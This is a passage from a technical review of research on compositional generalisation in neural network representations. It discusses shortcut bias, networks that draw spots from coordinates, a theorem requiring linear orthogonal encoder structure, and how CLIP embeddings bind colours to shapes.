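Their other failure, *shortcut bias*, depends on which combinations the training data omit. In this task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the correct category. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest version leaves out every input in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Guessing category 1 in the first context and category 2 in the second is then right for two thirds of the remaining inputs but wrong for all the omitted ones.

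A milder version omits only four of the nine feature pairs in that group, which lowers the shortcut's success rate in training to 9/16. Many representations that failed completely on the hardest version succeeded completely on this one. The representations were the same in both cases, so no score that depends on the representation alone could have predicted both results. The deep networks also did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the milder ones.

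### Drawing a spot from two coordinates

The representation stays fixed in these kernel models, but a deep network can mix the parts together again in later layers. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position in a square image. Separate groups of input units carried the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y. The training images covered every value of x and every value of y, but none had a spot in a large central region.

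The input representation is in effect the lookup table from the synthetic tests, with x and y as its two words, so its tree reconstruction error would be zero if the combining function joined vectors end to end. Yet when Liang and colleagues gave the networks coordinates in the central region, the networks produced several spots instead of one. Each output resembled a superposition of training images with the same x or the same y as the input. The researchers also found that the deeper the layer, the less independently the two coordinates affected it.

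Two changes helped. One was to give every coordinate value its own image-sized pattern inside the network and penalise complicated patterns. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The other was to add training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing only one coordinate. Trained on stripes alone, the network learned to draw two crossing stripes at unseen positions. When the training set also included some spots, it learned to draw spots there.

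Training with stripes also required less data. For an image N pixels wide, the number of examples needed grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but in proportion to N with stripes.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the network must separate the coordinates in the space of the output image, not only in an abstract code. They studied one simple task, so this may not be a general requirement. But the experiment shows that scoring a single layer can mislead, since the networks that failed would have had a perfect score at the input.

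### When linear structure is necessary

Under strict conditions, generalisation requires a particular structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies an image encoder whose vectors feed linear classifiers, one for each concept, such as colour or shape. The encoder stays fixed while the classifiers train on some combinations of concepts. The classifiers must then be right on all other combinations, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from.

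For concepts with two values each, they prove that the encoder's vectors must then have the form

z = u₁(value of concept 1) + … + u_k(value of concept k)

and that the change in z from switching one concept must be at right angles to the change from switching any other. The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent pushes a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. It covers training sets with just over half of all combinations, and small ones with one starting combination plus, for each concept, a copy in which only that concept changes. The converse also holds, so an encoder with this structure meets the requirements.

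The choice of training sets matters, as an illustrative example that isn't from the paper shows. The blue circle is at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue square at (0, 1) and the red square at (3, 2). These points don't form a parallelogram, so the representation isn't additive. If the red square is missing from training, the widest-margin boundaries are halfway between 0 and 1 on each axis, and the colour and shape classifiers both get the red square right. If the blue square is missing instead, the shape boundary is the line where the coordinates add up to 3, and the shape classifier calls the blue square a circle. If the red square were at (1, 1), the representation would be additive and the classifiers would succeed whichever object was missing.

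An encoder can thus generalise from one training set without having the structure the theorem requires. The theorem applies only when the encoder must generalise from all the training sets. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact agreement between training sets is an idealisation, and that in practice the encoder itself is trained once, on a single data set.

They also tested existing encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations in three image collections and tested them on other combinations. They also modelled each encoder's vectors as a sum of one part per concept and measured how much of the variation this explained. The R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Classifiers were more accurate on unseen combinations when they used encoders with a higher R², and an untrained encoder was among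 the lowest in both R² and accuracy.

This is a better test of prediction than the noise experiment because it compares many kinds of encoders on the same task. But the theory gives a reason to expect the link only for linear classifiers that read one concept at a time.

### When a sum is not enough

Representing a scene with several objects takes more than a sum of concept vectors. Adding the vectors for red, blue, square and circle gives the same result for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle. Keeping track of which colour goes with which shape is called *binding*. CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images near their captions, often fails at binding when matching images to captions.

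*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) measures how well sums of object vectors or concept vectors explain CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes, with untrained encoders and random vectors as controls. The table gives R² when the object and concept vectors can depend on the object's position in the description.

| Vectors | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
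| Random vectors | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Untrained text encoder | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Untrained image encoder | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The controls show that much of the additive structure is present before training. A sum of concepts explains 84% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors, but the remainder distinguishes the two scenes. When the researchers subtracted the concept parts, a linear classifier could still identify the objects with 99% accuracy, while accuracy on single concepts fell from 100% to 6%. A high score for additive structure is therefore weak evidence about binding.

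The binding study also cites the hypothesis about simple semantics functions and comes close to testing it. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its concepts, then checked whether the predicted vectors could be used to identify objects left out of that training. For CLIP's image encoder, accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with the largest network. The rule that turns concepts into CLIP's vectors therefore appears complicated, or at least hard for such networks to learn. Uselis and colleagues didn't calculate C(Z), and note that their measure of complexity depends on the kind of network that does the predicting.

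They then trained encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them before they reliably identified new ones. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Small networks could predict the vectors of the encoders that generalised, as expected under the hypothesis.

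These encoders combined colour and shape by a rule close to multiplication. As a simplified example, suppose red is 1, blue is 4, square is 2 and circle is 3. Adding all four numbers gives 10 both for a red square with a blue circle and for a blue square with a red circle. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 for the first scene and 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 for the second. Across about 500 encoders, those whose vectors better fitted a formula with such products were also more accurate on unseen objects.

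However, the score partly measures generalisation itself. An encoder without a rule for unseen objects is likely to give them erratic vectors, which no simple formula will fit. The researchers fitted the formula to half of all possible objects, so for any encoder trained on fewer than half, the fit included objects it had never seen. A poor fit then partly reflects the failure to generalise that it is meant to predict. A stricter test would calculate the score from the training objects alone, before testing the encoder on new ones.
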